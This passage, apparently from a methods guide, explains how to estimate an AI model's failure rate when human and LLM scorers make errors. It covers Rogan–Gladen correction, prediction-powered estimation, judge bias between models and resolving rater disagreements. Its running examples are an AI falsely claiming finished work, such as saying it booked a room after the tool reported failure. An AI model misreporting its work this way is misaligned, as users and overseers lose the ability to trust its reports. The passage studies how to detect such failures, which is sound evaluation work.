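Walter and Irwig compare the number of unknowns in a design with the number of independent figures its data provide. Estimating all the unknowns requires at least as many independent figures as unknowns.

| Design | Figures in the data | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| One scorer, one group of outputs | 1 | 3 |
| Two raters, one group | 3 | 5 |
| Two raters, two groups with different true rates | 6 | 6 |
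| Three raters, one group | 7 | 7 |

Two raters produce a table of four counts, but the total is fixed, so only three are free to vary. There are five unknowns: the true failure rate and each rater's sensitivity and specificity. Counting the unknowns this way assumes that the raters' errors are independent, meaning that once we know whether a transcript is a failure, one rater's mistake on it doesn't make the other's more likely.

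Scores from two independent raters narrow the range of possible true failure rates considerably but do not determine the rate. In the double-scored subset, both raters marked 12 of the 200 transcripts as failures, the primary scorer alone marked 6, the second rater alone marked 4, and neither marked the other 178. If neither rater ever raises a false alarm, these counts imply a true rate of 12%, with sensitivities of 0.75 and 0.67. If neither ever misses a failure, they imply a true rate of 5.9%, with specificities of 0.97 and 0.98. Leaving aside sampling error, the counts fit every true rate between 5.9% and 12% and none outside that range.

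Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two raters are enough if they score two groups with different true rates. Their example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, in 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a study at a sanatorium. In the school district, where tuberculosis was rare, most disagreements came from false alarms. In the sanatorium, where it was common, most came from misses. Together, the two groups reveal both kinds of error:

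| | Mantoux | Tine |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms among people without tuberculosis | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Misses among people with tuberculosis | 3.4% | 3.1% |

The estimated true rates were 2.7% and 71.7%. Hui and Walter could check part of this result because other researchers had given both tests to 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis. The tests missed 3.0% and 3.3% of these patients, close to the estimated miss rates.

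The same counts also fit a mirror-image solution, in which "positive" means healthy and "negative" means ill. Ruling it out requires assuming that at least one test is better than chance.

*Latent class evaluation of the performance of serological tests*, a study of *Brucella* infection in Tanzanian livestock, lists three core assumptions of the method. The true rates must differ between the two groups, each test must perform equally well in both groups, and the tests' errors must be independent. An evaluator could easily satisfy the first assumption by scoring some ordinary tasks and some in which the tools are rigged to fail. The second is harder to defend because a rigged tool may leave an obvious error message in the log, while failures in ordinary tasks may be subtler, so the raters' sensitivity would differ between the groups.

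Three raters can do without a second group. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave a procedure for estimating each rater's errors when nobody knows the true labels:

1. Make a provisional guess at each item's true label, for example from the majority.
2. Estimate each rater's error rates as if those guesses were correct.
3. Use the error rates to calculate how likely each item is to be a failure, giving more weight to the better raters.
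4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Walter and Irwig fitted the same kind of model to 1,692 chest X-rays of asbestos workers, which three radiologists had checked for thickening of the lung lining. The first radiologist marked 5.2% of the X-rays, close to the estimated true rate of 5.4%. By the model's estimates, the rates were close because the radiologist's errors almost cancelled out, with about 21 of 91 true cases missed and about 18 false alarms. Even with this many X-rays, the 95% interval for the radiologist's miss rate was wide, roughly 2% to 45%, because so few of the men had the condition.

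The second radiologist appeared to make more errors of both kinds than the other two. Walter and Irwig caution that the other two may instead have made the same mistakes as each other, which would make the second look worse. They doubt that errors are generally independent, since clinicians with similar training tend to misjudge the same patients. Shared mistakes look like agreement, so the model underestimates everyone's error rates. Three raters provide no spare figures for testing whether errors are independent. Four raters provide 15 figures for 9 unknowns, which allows a test, although it may fail to detect errors that aren't independent.

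Three runs of one LLM judge can be treated as three raters if their ratings are independent given the true label. Under that condition, according to *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), three ratings per item are enough to estimate the judge's error rates. Repeated runs seldom meet the condition, because a judge that consistently misclassifies some kinds of item makes the same mistake in each run. The paper proposes a model for correlated repeats.

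### Does using the same scorer make a comparison safe?

A common defence of single-scorer results is that the scorer's errors cancel when the same scorer rates both models. That works for a constant bias in severity subscores, but not for errors on failure events, even if the scorer has the same sensitivity and specificity for both models. Subtracting one model's observed rate from the other's gives:

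observed difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A scorer with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 shrinks the difference between two failure rates by a factor of 0.87, so true rates of 10% and 8% appear 1.7 points apart instead of 2. Scoring errors distort the ratio between the two rates much more when failures are rare. If a developer halves a model's failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, the observed rate falls only from 3.9% to 3.4%, because about 3 points of each figure are false alarms.

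If a scorer is better than chance and has the same error rates for both models, the observed difference between them keeps its true direction. Different error rates can reverse it. Suppose the scorer's sensitivity is 0.90 for both models, but its specificity is 0.97 for model A and 0.92 for model B, perhaps because B writes long progress reports full of phrases that resemble claims of finished work. True failure rates of 10% for A and 8% for B then appear as 11.7% and 14.6%. B appears to fail more often than A, although the scorer is right on 94% of the transcripts overall. With the other values unchanged, the order reverses when B's specificity is below about 0.95.

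*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers, and two LLM judges marked each response as correct or incorrect. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the judges' raw scores put it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 for one judge and 0.18 for the other on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's. Because both judges ranked the models in the wrong order, adding the second would have seemed to confirm the first one's ranking.

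Fiedler's results for mathematics are less dramatic but perhaps more worrying, because the differences in judge quality between the two models were small enough to be due to chance, and a check would not have flagged them. Gemma was actually 0.3 points ahead, but the judges' scores put it 4.6 and 3.8 points behind. When two models are nearly tied, even a slight imbalance in the scorer's errors can make the wrong one appear clearly ahead.

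The same problem arises when evaluators compare one model under different prompts. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about cities, films and scientists that do not exist, then followed up with prompts that applied different kinds of pressure. An automatic scorer flagged answers that made unsupported claims. Its overall F1 score against a reference rater was 0.916, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. The audit had only 48 answers per prompt, so those differences could be due to chance.

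Crayton then had the reference rater score 300 matched sets of answers. With the automatic scorer, a follow-up that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than a neutral one. With the reference rater, the gap was 2.3 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. Two other comparisons had the same direction with both scorers. Because the reference rater was an LLM, these results show that the conclusion depends on the scorer but don't establish which scorer was right.

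Crayton's derivation shows where such distortions come from. Each condition's observed rate equals its true rate plus a net error, which is false alarms minus misses as a share of all outputs. The comparison is off by the difference between the two conditions' net errors. In the example with models A and B, the net errors are 1.7 and 6.6 points, so the comparison shifts by 4.9 points, turning A's 2-point excess into a 2.9-point deficit.

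Results from a single scorer support claims of large differences between models better than claims of small ones. If two models had the same true failure rate, the gap between their observed rates would be a weighted average of the between-model gaps in the scorer's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, so it could not exceed the larger of the two. Observed rates of 40% and 10% could therefore come from models with the same true failure rate only if one of the scorer's error rates differed by at least 30 points between them. Crayton estimates that about 20 non-failures per condition would be enough to detect a difference in false-alarm rates of roughly that size, while detecting a 10-point difference would take about 290.

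### When the score barely moves

Evaluators also use a single scorer to track one model over time, but the score can stay nearly steady when the model's output changes a lot. Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, repeated an earlier evaluation of a small coding model on 421 problems, using an LLM judge that read the code without running it. For a version of the model trained on a judge's rewards, the share of answers that were invalid Python rose from 0.42% in the first run to 66.90% in the second, mostly because of stray closing brackets. The judge's score fell only from 96.67% to 93.95%.

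The choice of score partly explains this. Pass@32 is the estimated chance that the judge approves at least one of 32 answers to a problem, so a model could write mostly broken code and still score well. The judge also distinguished poorly between broken and valid code. In the second run, it approved 83% of the valid answers and 61% of the invalid ones. By the formula for observed differences, that reduces a change in validity to about 23% of its true size, so a 66.5-point rise in invalid answers should lower the approval rate by about 15 points. The actual gap in approval rates between the damaged model and the undamaged base model was 16 points. With 128 attempts per problem, the gap was 0.7 points.

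Fetanat could not establish what had damaged the answers, because the records of the original model files and settings were incomplete. The judge scored the two runs separately, so a change in its standards may also have affected the comparison. Even so, a syntax check that takes almost no effort to run revealed a problem that barely showed in the judge's headline score. An evaluator looking for false reports of finished work could similarly count the transcripts whose tool logs contain an error. If that count tripled and the failure rate stayed the same, the evaluator would check the scorer first.

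### Internal consistency is not a substitute

Some statistics appear to measure a scorer's reliability without a second score. When a rubric has several yes/no items, an evaluator can calculate a coefficient such as KR-20 from one scorer's results, without reference labels. KR-20 measures how consistently outputs that satisfy one item also satisfy the others.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tested what this coefficient can show about a judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers for ten specific points each. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. On the 180 answers with usable output, KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the error-free ones. An evaluator who interpreted 0.52 as the judge's reliability would rate a perfect scorer as equally mediocre.

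KR-20 cannot separate the judge's errors from other variation because the same judge gives every verdict. The coefficient compares variation between answers with variation between rubric items, and the judge's errors are mixed into both. In Zhu's simulations, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 for a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.7%, depending on how much the answers varied in quality. This effect, called range restriction, also occurs with correlations.

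The figures were nearly identical partly by luck. If the judge's errors had been scattered at random, KR-20 would have averaged 0.47, but they clustered within answers, which raised it again. Mistakes can therefore raise the coefficient as well as lower it. The judge's weakness was leniency. It accepted 10.4% of the points that were absent and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. This could not be detected from KR-20, only by comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct ones.

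### What one scorer's results do support

Sometimes only one qualified person is available, and the report has to be clear about what that person's judgements can show. Fox and colleagues do this well. One physician checked 94 items from their study of clinical notes. They disclose that the physician was an author who had helped design the materials being checked. They also disclose that no item appeared twice, so they could not measure the physician's consistency.

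Fox and colleagues also separate blinded judgements from what they call endorsements, in which the physician saw a verdict and did not object to it. Four stages of the check had perfect scores, but each contained only six to ten items, so the lower bounds of their 95% intervals were between 61% and 72%. They conclude that these results rule out gross failure but not smaller problems.

In Fox and colleagues' study, the physician blindly regraded the severity of ten missing facts that the automated system had called critical, and agreed about only one. With a single rater, this result can't show whether the system was too severe or the physician too lenient. Fox and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the physician because, in a companion study, a clinician from outside the team used the same rubric and leaned in the opposite direction. However, the two clinicians graded different material,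 so a second reading of the same ten facts would have been stronger evidence.

A single scorer can still establish that a failure happened. If the report quotes the model's claim that it sent an email and the log entry showing that it did not, readers can confirm the failure without relying on the scorer. Confirmed failures also set a minimum for the failure rate, so if people verify 40 of the 105 marked transcripts this way, the true rate among the 1,000 is at least 4%. A single scorer who finds no failures can't establish that there were none, because they may have missed some.

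One scorer's labels are also a good source of hypotheses. If most of the 105 marked transcripts involve a tool that timed out, the evaluator has reason to suspect that timeouts cause false reports. The pattern might instead reflect where the scorer looked most carefully, so the evaluator needs to test the hypothesis on new transcripts, preferably with a second rater.

A provisional rate is also useful if the report describes it as a count of the scorer's marks, as in "The primary scorer marked 105 of 1,000 transcripts as failures." That statement is accurate even if the scorer made errors. Concluding that "the model fails 10.5% of the time" requires further assumptions, which the formula at the start of this section shows. A provisional rate may be enough to decide whether the problem deserves a fuller evaluation, but not whether a model meets a release limit of 10%.

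Finally, the result can become a baseline that someone else rescores later, if the evaluator keeps the necessary records. Fetanat recommends saving the outputs, the judge's inputs and verdicts, the generation settings, and checksums that identify the exact model files. The rubric belongs on that list too. When a new model is released, one scorer can then rate the old and new transcripts together, in random order and without knowing which model produced each. Comparing the new model's score with the old published score would mix any change in the model with any change in the scorer.

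## How can second scores correct a reported failure rate?

Kappa measures how much two raters disagree, but correcting a failure rate also depends on which rater was wrong. In the double-scored subset, the primary scorer alone marked 6 transcripts as failures and the second rater alone marked 4. Swapping those numbers would leave kappa at 0.68, because its formula treats the raters alike. But the primary scorer's failure rate would then be one percentage point below the second rater's instead of one point above, so a correction would have to raise the reported rate instead of lowering it.

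*Assessing Diagnostic Tests* (2012) uses kappa to adjust a medical test's sensitivity and specificity for experts' inconsistent readings, but those values still come from comparing the test with a reference. Correcting a failure rate likewise requires reference labels for some of the transcripts.

### Which labels can serve as the reference?

The second rater's labels can serve as the reference if the evaluator has reason to trust them more than the primary scorer's. For example, the primary scorer might be an LLM judge and the second rater an engineer who checks every claim against the tool log. If both raters are equally qualified, choosing one as the reference is arbitrary, and it is better to have a third person decide from the evidence. That person also needs to review some transcripts on which the raters agreed, since both may have made the same mistake.

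The correction estimates the rate the reference rater would have reported, which may differ from the true rate if the reference labels contain errors. If that rater misses a fifth of all failures and never raises a false alarm, a corrected rate of 10.1% implies a true rate of 12.6%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) shows that evaluators who know the human raters' error rates can correct human labels the same way they correct a judge's. Without those error rates, one human label per output is generally not enough to determine the true rate.

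When failures are rare, even a fairly accurate reference can make a scorer look much worse than it is. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (2023) gives an example with 1,000 cases, 100 of them truly positive. The reference labels 90% of the positives and 90% of the negatives correctly, and a classifier labels 80% of each correctly. If their errors are independent, the classifier appears to find only 50% of the positives, because half of the 180 cases that the reference labels positive are really negative.

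Shared errors can have the opposite effect. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (2015) gives a hypothetical example in which the reference test misses half of all infections. If a new test with a true sensitivity of 80% tends to miss the same patients, its sensitivity appears to be 96%.

Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, simulated corrections for a reference with known error rates. The better method worked when the two tests' errors were independent but failed when they were clearly correlated. It could also produce impossible values when fewer than 10% of cases were positive, as is true in the running example. Two LLM judges may make correlated errors, so using one as the reference for the other is risky even if its error rates have been measured.

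### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The formula for a single scorer's observed rate also works in reverse. If *p* is the observed failure rate, θ the true rate, Se the scorer's sensitivity and Sp its specificity, grouping the terms that contain θ turns it into:

p = θ(Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp)

Solving for θ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

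The numerator removes the false alarms the scorer would raise if nothing had failed. The denominator accounts for each additional failure adding less than one mark on average.

With the second rater as the reference, the primary scorer's sensitivity is 12/16 = 0.75 and its specificity is 178/184 = 0.967. For the 1,000 transcripts with one score, the correction is:

θ = (0.105 + 0.967 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.967 − 1) = 0.101

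The corrected rate of 10.1% is close to the original 10.5% only because the primary scorer's estimated errors, about 25 missed failures and 29 false alarms, nearly cancel out.

The corrected rate can also be negative, if the observed rate is lower than the estimated false-alarm rate. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, say this happens often. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give an example that comes close. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive, and the correction reduced this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. The estimate of specificity came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. A second false positive among them would have made the corrected rate about −1%.

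Evaluators can also get a negative rate by ignoring how they drew the sample. The primary scorer had flagged half of the transcripts in the enriched sample described earlier. Unweighted counts from that sample give a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.75, which produce a corrected rate of −21% for all 1,200 transcripts. Weighted counts give a sensitivity of 0.79, a specificity of 0.96 and a corrected rate of 8.7%.

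### Prediction-powered estimation

Prediction-powered estimation doesn't require sensitivity or specificity. It treats the primary scorer's labels as predictions of the reference labels, measures their average error in the double-scored subset, and subtracts that error from the rate in the larger set. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give its simplest form, which for the running example is:

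θ = 10.5% − (9.0% − 8.0%) = 9.5%

The two methods give different answers because the primary scorer marked 10.5% of the 1,000 transcripts but only 9.0% of the double-scored subset. Both start from the second rater's 8.0% and add some multiple of that 1.5-point difference:

| Method | Multiple of the 1.5-point difference | Failure rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second rater's 200 labels alone | 0 | 8.0% | 4.2% to 11.8% |
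| Prediction-powered, tuned | 0.54 | 8.8% | 5.9% to 11.8% |
| Prediction-powered, simplest form | 1 | 9.5% | 5.9% to 13.1% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.39 | 10.1% | 5.0% to 15.2% |

The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the whole 1.5-point difference reflects a higher true failure rate. Each additional failure adds only 0.717 marks on average, so the correction divides 1.5 by 0.717 and adds 2.1 points. The simplest prediction-powered estimate adds the 1.5 points unchanged.

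The tuned version uses the multiple that makes the estimate most precise. In the subset, the second rater confirmed 67% of the primary scorer's failure marks and found failures in 2% of the unmarked transcripts, so each extra mark predicts about 0.64 extra failures. Because the subset's own rate of marks is also uncertain, the multiple is this figure times 1,000/1,200, or 0.54.

Because the subset is a random draw, the 1.5-point difference could easily be chance, and the tuned estimate is the best choice here. The Rogan–Gladen correction is more useful when the reference labels come from material with a different failure rate. If the primary scorer has the same error rates on a new model that truly fails 20% of the time, it would mark 17.6% of that model's transcripts as failures. Rogan–Gladen would correct this to 20%, while the simplest prediction-powered estimate would subtract one point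 and give 16.6%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* confirms this advantage in simulations, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

### Why the corrected rate is so uncertain

The second rater found only 16 failures, so the estimate of sensitivity is imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 0.51 to 0.90. With specificity held fixed, those limits give Rogan–Gladen rates of 15.2% and 8.3%. Specificity is also uncertain because it depends on six apparent false alarms. The prediction-powered correction of one percentage point comes from the difference between those six false alarms and four apparent misses, and its margin of error is about ±3.1 points.

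*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* includes this uncertainty in the confidence interval. If *n* is the number of transcripts with one score, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of reference failures and non-failures, the variance of the Rogan–Gladen estimate is approximately:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

The three terms in the brackets come from the observed rate, the specificity and the sensitivity. After the paper's small-sample adjustments, the interval for the running example is 5.3% to 16.3%. An interval that ignored scoring errors would be 8.6% to 12.4%. Scoring more transcripts with the primary scorer would reduce only the first term. Even with unlimited transcripts, the margin of error before the small-sample adjustments would fall only from 5.1 to 4.4 percentage points.

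In the paper's simulations, which used 1,000 test items and 200 reference labels, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the judge's raw rate almost never did, except at a few true rates where the judge's errors canceled out. The paper also estimated how often people preferred each of six chatbots to its opponents, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The corrected intervals contained the human result in 95% to 99% of trials, but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average.

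The paper suggests that about 200 reference labels can give an interval narrower than 10 points, which seems optimistic. In its example, the judge accepts 30% of all answers and 30% of incorrect ones, so the corrected accuracy is about zero and the interval is cut off at zero, which narrows it. Even then, the paper's formula gives a width of about 13 points for 200 labels split equally between correct and incorrect answers. If the judge accepted 50% of all answers, the width would be about 21 points.

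Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the simplest prediction-powered estimate is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also compared the methods on human votes between pairs of chatbots, using 10% of the votes as reference labels. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 for the simplest prediction-powered estimate, and 27 to 30 for the tuned version and two equivalent methods. The 41 to 49 human votes in each reference set would have given narrower intervals, about 24 to 26 points, without any judge, because the judges were too weak to add useful information.

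A correction is therefore worthwhile only if it gives a more precise estimate than the reference labels alone. In the running example, the tuned estimate is more precise, but the Rogan–Gladen estimate is not. Choi and colleagues compared Rogan–Gladen correction with direct human checking for 56 pairs of judge and evaluated model on MMLU-Pro. Even with unlimited judgements from the judge, the correction required fewer human labels for only six pairs. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it as the judge would have required four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly.

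When reference labels are scarce, evaluators can also restrict the judge's error rates to plausible values. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but keep each error rate within a 75% interval calculated from the human-labelled outputs. This can reduce random error but introduce some bias. In their tests, it reduced mean squared error by at most about 9%, or at most about 30% when they also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence.

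### How a correction can make a comparison worse

The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, a quantity called Youden's J. When J is close to zero, the division magnifies any error in the observed rate. With a J of 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of 10 points in the corrected rate.

Evaluators can save money by measuring a judge's error rates on one model and reusing them for another, but this limits the correction when the two models are compared. The specificity terms cancel, so the corrected difference is the observed difference divided by J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). If J is positive, the correction widens the gap but cannot change which model has the higher failure rate.

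Correcting two models' scores with shared error rates can make a wrong comparison worse. In Fiedler's biology comparison, both judges' raw scores wrongly put Gemma about 12 points behind Qwen. The correction widened the gap to 33.0 points for one judge and 21.8 for the other, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. Those figures match the raw gaps divided by the judges' J values for Qwen. The judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers, so Qwen's error rates did not apply to them.

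Measuring error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty but left Rogan–Gladen intervals around 100 points wide. Tuned prediction-powered estimates with separate reference labels put Gemma ahead by 14.9 and 13.7 points, when the true difference was 4.8. Doubling the reference labels barely changed those estimates but narrowed the intervals, which excluded the true difference for both judges.

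Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the J values, all with confidence intervals. A large difference is a good reason not to share error rates between models, but sharing them can still distort the comparison when the difference is small. For mathematics, where the J values did not differ clearly and the models were nearly tied, the shared correction still increased Gemma's false deficit, to 8.9 and 5.7 points.

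### Correcting numeric subscores

The same subtraction works for average severity. With the second rater as the reference, the primary scorer's bias is the mean of the primary score minus the second score. Suppose the primary scorer's average severity is 0.80 for the 1,000 transcripts and 0.70 for the double-scored subset, where the second rater's average is 0.55. The bias is 0.15, so the corrected average for the full set is 0.65. If the score differences have a standard deviation of 1.2, the bias is uncertain by about ±0.17, so it might be zero.

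This correction applies only to the average. Subtracting 0.15 from every transcript's severity score would give harmless transcripts a score of −0.15. If all the disagreement were on the 18 transcripts that the primary scorer marked as failures, the average bias among them would be about 1.7 points. A failure rate based on a pass mark needs its own correction, using the yes/no labels that the pass mark produces.

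Subtracting a constant can also waste information if the bias changes along the scale. Chen and colleagues simulated a judge that gave scores of 1, 2 or 3 to outputs whose true averages were 1, 2 and anything from 3 to 9, respectively. Subtracting the average error still gave valid intervals, but estimating a separate true average for each judge score gave narrower ones. An evaluator could replace each of the primary scorer's severities with the second rater's average for transcripts with that severity, then subtract any average error that remains. But with about 18 failures spread across the scale, most of those averages would depend on two or three transcripts.

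Correcting the whole distribution of severities is even harder. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* extends the Rogan–Gladen correction to several categories by estimating how often the judge gives each score for each true score. On a scale from 0 to 10, this would require 110 separate probabilities, which is far too many to estimate from 200 double-scored transcripts.

### Estimating models and graders together

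Instead of correcting scores afterwards, an evaluator can estimate the models' performance and the graders' habits in one analysis. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, do this with Bayesian regression. For two graders and two evaluated models, the basic equation is:

φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model

Here φ is an underlying quality score, and estimated cut-offs divide it into the grades from 1 to 10. The grader variable is +1 for the LLM judge and −1 for the human, and the model variable is +1 for model A and −1 for model B. The judge's scores are therefore 2β₁ higher than the human's on the underlying scale, and model A's are 2β₂ higher than model B's. Unlike subtracting one grade from another, this method doesn't assume that the step from 3 to 4 is the same size as the step from 8 to 9.

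In one example, a fictional researcher and an LLM judge each grade 100 answers, 50 from model A and 50 from model B. The analysis shows that the judge is stricter than the researcher and that model A is better than model B. But the basic equation assumes that the judge is equally strict with both models, and a similar assumption failed in the biology comparison. Dubois and colleagues therefore add a term for each combination of grader and model, which can show whether a judge favours models from its own developer.

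The regression can also show whether low agreement comes from a constant difference in strictness. In another example, Krippendorff's alpha is below zero but rises substantially when the analysis removes each grader's average effect from the predicted scores. The graders mostly agreed about which answers were better but differed in how high they scored them.

All the examples use simulated data, so they show that the method can recover patterns built into the data, but not how well it describes real graders. The regression also cannot show which grader is right. If the human and the judge share a bias, it will appear as a difference between the models or the questions, so the analysis needs trustworthy reference labels as much as the simpler corrections do.

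## What should be done about disagreements, and what should a report state?

The two raters in the running example disagreed about ten transcripts. Kappa reflects the number of disagreements but not their causes, and the remedy depends on the cause. Rewriting a badly worded rule can resolve disagreements that more practice won't, but it won't stop a tired rater from missing an error message.

After computing agreement, the evaluator can look for the cause by showing each rater the evidence behind the other's label:

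- If one rater changes their label at once, it was a slip.
- If both agree on what the model did but not on whether it counts as a failure, the rubric is unclear.
- If both need a fact that the transcript doesn't contain, context is missing.
- If each accepts the other's label as reasonable, the output supports two readings.

### An example of each cause

Suppose the model writes "I've booked the room" after the calendar tool returned a message that the room was unavailable. The second rater scrolls past the message and marks "no failure". The evaluator should correct this slip in the final labels but keep the original label in the agreement figures. If such slips are common, shorter rating sessions or software that highlights every error in the log may help.

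In another transcript, the model says an upload is done, then notices two messages later that it failed and tells the user. The rubric counts any false claim of finished work but has no rule for claims the model later corrects. The evaluator should add one and rescore every transcript it affects.

Suppose the model writes "I've told Priya" and the log shows a message posted to a finance channel. Whether the claim is true depends on whether Priya belongs to that channel, which rewording the rubric would not settle. The evaluator should look this up and give both raters the answer. If nobody can find out, the raters should label the transcript "cannot tell", and the report should state how many transcripts received that label.

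Finally, suppose the model writes "I've gone through all twelve contracts", and the log shows that it opened all twelve but read only the first page of each. "Gone through" can mean "read in full" or "looked over", and there is nothing further to check. The evaluator should record that both labels are defensible and count the case by a rule chosen in advance.

Raters can also notice the same event in a long transcript but mark it in different places. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026), a paper about labelled data in education, gives an eleven-line extract from a maths lesson in which two coders marked student errors. When the student wrongly answered "17u", one coder marked the answer and the other marked the tutor's reply, "Not quite". Both also marked the software's error message. Kappa for the whole extract is only 0.21, although both coders noticed the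 wrong answer. A rule about which line to mark would remove this kind of disagreement.

Suppose a third person reviews the ten disagreements in the running example, with these results:

| Cause | Marked by primary scorer only | Marked by second rater only | Third person's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 2 | 2 | 3 failures, 1 non-failure |
| Unclear wording | 3 | 0 | 3 non-failures |
| Missing context | 0 | 1 | 1 non-failure |
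| Two readings | 1 | 1 | 2 that support either label |

The slips go in both directions, but all three disagreements about wording arose because the primary scorer counted claims that the model later corrected. These are 3 of the primary scorer's 18 failure marks. If the same share holds for the 105 marks on the other transcripts, the new rule would remove about 17 of them.

### Why a revised rubric needs fresh transcripts

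The evaluator wrote the rule about corrections to settle three known transcripts, so the raters' agreement on those three doesn't show whether they will agree on new ones. For example, if the model writes "I may need to double-check that upload", the raters might disagree about whether this is a correction. Testing the rule therefore requires a fresh random sample that the raters score independently.

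Thomas and colleagues criticise studies that report discussing disagreements until kappa reached a threshold such as 0.80. In the running example, settling just four of the ten disagreements, two as failures and two as non-failures, would raise kappa from 0.68 to 0.81.

A fresh sample may still be too small to show that the rubric has improved. If the new rule halved the disagreements in another 200 transcripts, kappa would rise to about 0.84. That increase is about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The evaluator should report both kappas with their intervals and say which version of the rubric was used for each.

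### Which label counts?

The failure count among the 200 double-scored transcripts depends on the rule for combining labels:

| Rule | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The primary scorer's label stands | 18 | 9% |
| Either rater's mark is enough | 22 | 11% |
| Both raters must mark a failure | 12 | 6% |
| A third person settles disagreements | 15, plus 2 that support either label | 7.5% to 8.5% |

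Dropping disputed transcripts is close to requiring both marks, since it leaves 12 failures in 190 transcripts, or 6.3%.

To see which rule gives the most accurate rate, suppose again that each rater has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, with independent errors:

| True failure rate | One scorer | Either rater | Both raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.7% | 15.2% | 8.2% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 6.8% | 0.9% |

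Counting a failure only when both raters mark it works well for rare failures because two raters seldom raise a false alarm about the same transcript. The advantage shrinks if they tend to make the same mistakes. This rule also misses 19% of true failures, compared with 1% when one mark from either rater is enough, so a team that wants to investigate every possible failure should require only one mark.

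Both rules need two scores per transcript, but 1,000 of the 1,200 transcripts have only one. Applying the "either" rule to the 200 transcripts with two scores and the primary scorer's labels to the rest would mix two definitions of failure in one rate. The evaluator should use the primary scorer's labels throughout and report any correction separately.

A medical study shows how much the rule for resolving disagreements can matter. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (Li, Mo and colleagues, September 2026) compared an AI system with practising audiologists on 58 simulated patients. Two of four blinded audiologists scored each consultation on 21 items, including seven yes/no items. A consultation failed a yes/no item only if both raters marked "no". The AI failed the item on appropriate escalation once, and the human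 audiologists failed it 17 times.

The study's average scores also show how many consultations would have failed if one "no" had been enough:

| Item | Rule | AI failures | Human failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate escalation | Both raters | 1 | 17 |
| Appropriate escalation | Either rater | 24 | 37 |
| Appropriate investigations | Both raters | 1 | 2 |
| Appropriate investigations | Either rater | 7 | 24 |

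The AI did better under both rules, but the size of its lead depended heavily on the rule. On escalation, the difference was moderate under the other rule and seventeenfold under the strict one. On investigations, the AI and the humans looked almost equal under the strict rule, although the humans received 26 "no" marks and the AI 8.

The AI's single failure on escalation is also weak evidence that it rarely got escalation wrong. Raters gave its consultations 25 "no" marks, and only one consultation received two of them. Random marking would have produced two or three such consultations. Li and colleagues report low intraclass correlations for all seven yes/no items, from 0.02 to 0.33, and point out that several items had nearly all "yes" answers, which can make the coefficient unstable. They state their rule clearly, and readers can check the alternative using the published averages.

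### When both labels are defensible

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that forcing raters to choose one label can lead an evaluator to pick the wrong LLM judge. The paper uses "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a rater could reasonably give more than one label because context is missing or the definition is incomplete. Two raters may both see that a transcript supports either label, but choose differently because the form allows only one answer.

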